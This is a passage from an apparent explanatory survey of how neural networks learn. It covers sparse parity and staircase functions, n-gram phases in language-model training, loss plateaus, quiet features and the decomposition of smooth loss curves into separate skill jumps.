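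Gradient descent doesn't test guesses one at a time, but it benefits in much the same way. Consider a single neuron with a smooth response curve and small weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the three bits. Keeping only the largest term in each gradient and setting the constants to 1, the weights grow at these rates:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | w₂w₃ | w₁w₃ | w₁w₂ |
| Staircase | 1 | w₁ | w₁w₂ |

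On the parity, no weight can grow without the other two. If all three start at 0.01, they reach 1 at time 99, and if they start at 0.001, they reach it at time 999. On the staircase, w₁ grows immediately and speeds up the growth of w₂, and the two together speed up the growth of w₃. Starting from 0.01, the three weights reach 1 at about times 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7, and smaller starting values hardly change these times.

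Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved a version of this for wide two-layer networks that see each example only once. In their setting, a network can learn the staircase, but not the three-bit parity, from a number of examples proportional to n. They also found that a function is learnable in this way only if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. This rule excludes x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, because the second term introduces two.

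A network can learn nearly every function that obeys the rule. One exception is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which doesn't change if you swap bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4. Because of this symmetry, the network's weights on bits 1 and 2 stay equal, as do those on bits 3 and 4, so it can't learn that bit 1 pairs with bit 3 and bit 2 with bit 4. Choosing the coefficients of the terms at random removes such exceptions.

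In a simulation with 100 bits and 100 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained networks on a staircase function with four terms. The networks learned the terms one after another, from shortest to longest.

### From single words to longer phrases

Ordinary text contains something like a staircase, where each extra word of context a model uses can lower its loss. Suppose a model has to predict "time" in "once upon a time". If it uses only word frequencies, it might give "time" a probability of 0.2%. Using "a" might raise the probability to 1%, using "upon a" to 20%, and using "once upon a" to 95%. The loss on this word would fall from 6.2 nats to 4.6, then 1.6, then 0.05.

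A model that ignores the earlier words in a text in effect averages over everything they might have been. Some words are still much more likely than others after this averaging, whereas in parity, averaging over even one unknown bit leaves the two labels equally likely.

Language models seem to learn shorter patterns first. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from the Pythia models, a set of GPT-2 models and 18 small models they trained themselves. The 18 included Mamba and RWKV models, which are not transformers.

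The researchers recorded the log probability that each checkpoint assigned to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. They compared these with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting how often a word follows the previous n − 1 words in a training corpus. A 1-gram probability is the word's frequency, while a 5-gram probability also depends on the four words before it.

The models' predictions first became most similar to word frequencies, then to 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As they became more similar to the probabilities for longer sequences, they became less similar to those for shorter ones, especially in the larger models. The pattern was almost identical across random seeds. From step 80 on, the log probabilities from the three model designs correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

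Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's log probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the point in training when word frequency mattered most, these three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. This share later fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models.

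These results show that partial solutions account for much of what a model predicts, particularly early on, but not that learning one partial solution makes the next easier, as it does on the staircase. A model might learn short patterns first simply because they are more common and give a stronger signal, even if it could have learned the longer ones without them. One could separate these explanations by training models on artificial text in which word pairs carry no information but longer sequences do, and checking whether the models learn the longer sequences more slowly.

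Some changes inside the model also seem to be concentrated in time. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) tracked interpretable features across checkpoints and found that most began to form around one point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. They describe a phase of statistical learning followed by one of feature learning. A model could therefore lower its loss through simple word statistics for a while before most of its lasting features begin to form.

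### Partial answers that lead nowhere

A partial solution doesn't always prevent a plateau. A learner trained on the function x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ improves when it finds the first bit, but that bit doesn't help it find the other three, so it still has to learn an ordinary three-bit parity.

Gopalani and Hu found plateaus of this kind in small transformers on several tasks. Besides the sums of neighbouring numbers described earlier, they trained models to add numbers of up to four digits, writing the answer from right to left. During the plateau, the model could already predict the leading digit of the answer, which is 1 if the sum reaches 10,000 and 0 otherwise, but it got most of the other digits wrong. During their plateaus, a model trained to keep a running total got only the first number right, which it could copy, and a model trained to rearrange a sequence in a given order produced the right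 items in the wrong order.

Something similar happened while the small transformer that learned induction from handwritten characters stayed at 50% accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that early in training, heads in its first layer directly helped lower the loss. By the end of training, removing their direct contribution to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The model had replaced at least part of its early solution instead of building on it.

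Gopalani and Hu also noticed that models on a plateau tend to repeat the same output. In the task with neighbouring sums, the share of output numbers followed by the same number rose to about 80% within 50 steps. The model's internal vectors at different positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Both measures began to fall while the loss was still nearly flat. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at only about 0.6.

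The same signs appeared early in the training of full-size language models. Pythia models of four sizes generated eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between the vectors was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training, but it rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the first public checkpoint, to 0.43 at step 600.

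Early reliance on word frequency is a simpler explanation for this than a parity-like plateau. A model that has learned only which tokens are common makes nearly the same prediction whatever the text, so its internal vectors should be almost parallel and its most likely next token should be the same each time. Michaelov and colleagues found that models do rely mainly on word frequency at first. Learning frequencies lowers the loss a great deal on ordinary text but very little in the artificial task, where every input number is equally common. The same internal state can therefore occur during rapid improvement on text and during a plateau in the artificial task.

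### Useful features behind a flat loss

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that a transformer can learn something useful while its loss stays flat. They trained transformers on ten standard computing problems, such as adding binary numbers and exploring a network of connected points, in 18,544 runs that varied model size, data quantity and training settings. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss changed little over a wide range of computing budgets and then fell steeply. Losses also fell abruptly within single training runs.

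The researchers used probes to look for the intermediate results that a textbook method would compute. When the task was adding numbers, for example, they looked for the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. For several tasks, the probes could detect such features before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features".

Binary addition shows how a feature can be useful and still have no effect on the loss. Each digit of the answer is the parity of three bits, the carry and one digit from each number, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are random, a model that computes the carry but doesn't use both input digits has a 50% chance of predicting the answer digit correctly, the same as guessing.

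In decimal addition, a model that uses the two digits in a column but not the carry narrows that column's answer from ten possibilities to two. If both are equally likely, its loss on that digit is 0.7 nats instead of 2.3. The base in which numbers are written can therefore change how much a partial solution reduces the loss.

To check whether the trained models needed the quiet features, the researchers removed the direction that a probe had found from the model's activations. They compared the effect on accuracy with that of removing a random direction. For binary addition, the differences in percentage points were:

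| Length of the numbers | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the carry | −41 | −50 | −75 |
| Removing the next digit of the first number | 0 | −93 | −6 |

The carry clearly matters at every length. The result for the digit is erratic, perhaps because the model has other ways to get a digit that is already in its input. Removing the list of nodes still to visit in the network-exploration task lowered performance by 44 points, while removing the quiet feature in another task lowered it by only 4.

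In multiplication and the network-exploration task, the loss declined slowly before its steep drop instead of staying flat, so features learned in that period may have contributed to the slow decline. In the runs with the most computing power, the probes' accuracy rose and then fell for many quiet features, which suggests that those models represented the same information differently or used another method.

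This study is much closer to parity than most evidence from language models. The researchers could read specific intermediate results from the network while its answers were barely improving. But they chose these tasks because they have exact answers and little room for shortcuts. The study shows that transformers can make hidden progress, but not that they often do when learning from ordinary text.

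### How separate jumps add up to a smooth curve

The average loss of a language model falls smoothly, but this does not rule out sudden gains in individual skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues showed this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) with a task made of many parities. One part of each input indicates which of 500 parity tasks to solve, and the other contains 100 random bits. Each task depends on its own set of three bits. The frequency of the i-th most common task is proportional to i^(−1.4), so the most common task appears about 6,000 times as often as the least common.

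The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The network learned common tasks earlier than rare ones, so the drops came at different times and the average loss fell smoothly. A task half as common as another took about 1.75 times as long to learn.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out a formula for these curves. They treat the strength of each skill as the product of two numbers that grow together. If s₀ is the share of the skill present at the start and p is the frequency of the task, the share learned by time t is

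s(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/s₀ − 1) × e^(−cpt))

where c sets the overall speed of learning. Take four tasks, each twice as common as the next, with s₀ = 0.001. Choose the unit of time so that the network has half-learned the most common task at time 1. The loss on each task is (1 − s)², and the average weights each task by its frequency:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (53% of examples) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
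| Task B (27%) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Task C (13%) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Task D (7%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At time 4, the average loss has fallen by 90%, but the loss on task D is still 0.94. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the network had almost finished learning, although it had hardly started on one of the four tasks.

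Nam and colleagues adjusted the learning speed in their formula to match a two-layer network learning a single task. The formula then predicted roughly when a similar network would learn each of five tasks. The real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each task because its neurons learned at different rates. In a transformer, the tasks also emerged in order of frequency, with the predicted spacing.

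The tasks in these experiments do not interact, and the input always indicates which one to solve. Language skills, by contrast, overlap, and some depend on others. A model might learn a rare skill early if it has already learned most of what that skill requires from a common one, or late if a common shortcut interferes, as seems to happen with some grammatical contrasts.

### Looking for jumps inside real loss curves

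Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia models. They measured the loss of models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens and plotted each token's loss against model size. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes.

They call a token monogenic if predicting it needs one skill and polygenic if several skills help, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many. The word "parade" in a report about a carnival could be polygenic, since both the topic and the grammar of the sentence make it easier to predict.

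These curves show changes with model size, not training time. The researchers had only one run of each size, and they acknowledge that some of the drops could be noise. They also measured the losses of the four smallest models throughout training and found that a growing share of tokens had a loss near zero. Many separate jumps would produce this pattern, but so would gradual improvement on each token.

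Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose loss would change the model's weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off at roughly the rate their theory predicts, but this is weak support because the same method gave an exponent of about −1.1 instead of −1.4 on the parity tasks, where they knew the true frequencies.

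They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. They add that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Most tokens improve at several model sizes, but this is equally consistent with many small jumps and with none.

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for jumps over training time, with the method that separated carrying from the other parts of addition. They call it POLCA. It divides each token's change in loss between directions in weight space:

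contribution of a direction ≈ slope of the token's loss along it × distance the weights moved along it

If the loss falls by 0.3 nats per unit of distance along a direction and the weights move 0.1 units that way, that direction accounts for an improvement of about 0.03 nats. The researchers also add a correction for curvature. Adding up these contributions over training gives every token a separate curve for each direction. The researchers chose the directions in which the overall loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints.

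The researchers applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, they dropped four along which the average loss had risen. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group of tokens with similar curves had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed suddenly along a direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they found jumps only very early in training.

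Movement in one direction had opposite effects on the model's predictions for two groups of phrases. The first group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", while the second contained phrases that look similar but do something else, such as items in a list. Improvements in one group were generally larger than the declines in the other. The model may have been learning to tell the two constructions apart.

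POLCA therefore recovered recognisable pieces of grammar from real training without anyone specifying them in advance. But the standard was fairly low, since a direction met it if the researchers could describe just one of its groups simply, and they chose the final descriptions by hand. The method would also be difficult to apply to large models, because it needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

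### When parts are useful only together

Sparse parity and at least some sudden skill gains in language models may share a mechanism. When a skill depends on the product of several parts, the gradient for each part includes the product of the other parts' strengths. Each part therefore grows slowly at first and then quickly, as the relevant weights do in the three-bit parity network.

Text can weaken this effect by rewarding the parts separately. Suppose three parts all have strength w, starting at 0.01, and the skill depends on w³. Without any separate reward, each part grows at the rate w². Now add a constant pull r towards each part, so that

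dw/dt = w² + r

Ignoring the slowdown as the skill nears completion, the waiting times are:

| Separate reward r | Time until the product reaches 1% | Time until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 35 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

A separate reward of 0.01 is a hundredth of the parts' full-strength pull on one another, but it shortens the wait by a factor of more than seven. With a reward of 0.1, the rise from 1% to 50% takes about half of the total time instead of 3%, so the gain no longer looks very sudden. In a real model, the reward would differ between parts and probably fade as each part improved, but the example shows how the same mechanism could produce sudden gains on parity and gradual ones in text.

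Barak and colleagues proved that the mechanism produces the plateau in the idealised parity network. The best evidence that it does so for induction is Singh and colleagues' clamping experiment, but they trained their model on labelled characters, not on text.

Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models on ordinary text, and the jump came earlier. This also fits the mechanism, since those models had fewer parts to learn together. But the researchers didn't measure whether the remaining parts sped up one another's growth, and a simpler circuit might form sooner for other reasons.

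For grammar, the mechanism is still a conjecture. Attending to a grammatically related word is useful only if later layers can use the information, and later layers can learn to use it only if some attention head supplies it, so the two would depend on each other as the mechanism requires. Chen and colleagues showed that suppressing this attention prevents the jump in BERT, but they did not show that the attention and the layers that use it developed together before the jump.

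Each arithmetic rule that researchers found in Pythia is useful on its own, so multiplicative interactions between parts can't explain much of the overall improvement in arithmetic. A single rule may still depend on several parts, such as a head that copies a number and a neuron that responds to it. If so, each rule could appear in its own small jump.

On this account, a skill can jump without any one component jumping, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also points out. Finding when the loss drops is therefore not enough to identify the parts responsible. The survey connects plateaus in the loss with saddle points, where the loss is almost flat although it could still fall in some direction. When every part of a product is close to zero, the network is near a saddle point. If the network has several skills to learn, it may pass several saddle points in turn, improving quickly between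 them. According to the survey, researchers have not yet fully established whether this explains how attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

Researchers could repeat the clamping experiment on a small language model trained on ordinary text. If the mechanism is the same, supplying all but one of the parts should remove most of the plateau. Supplying a part that the text rewards even without the others should make much less difference, because the model would have learned that part early anyway.
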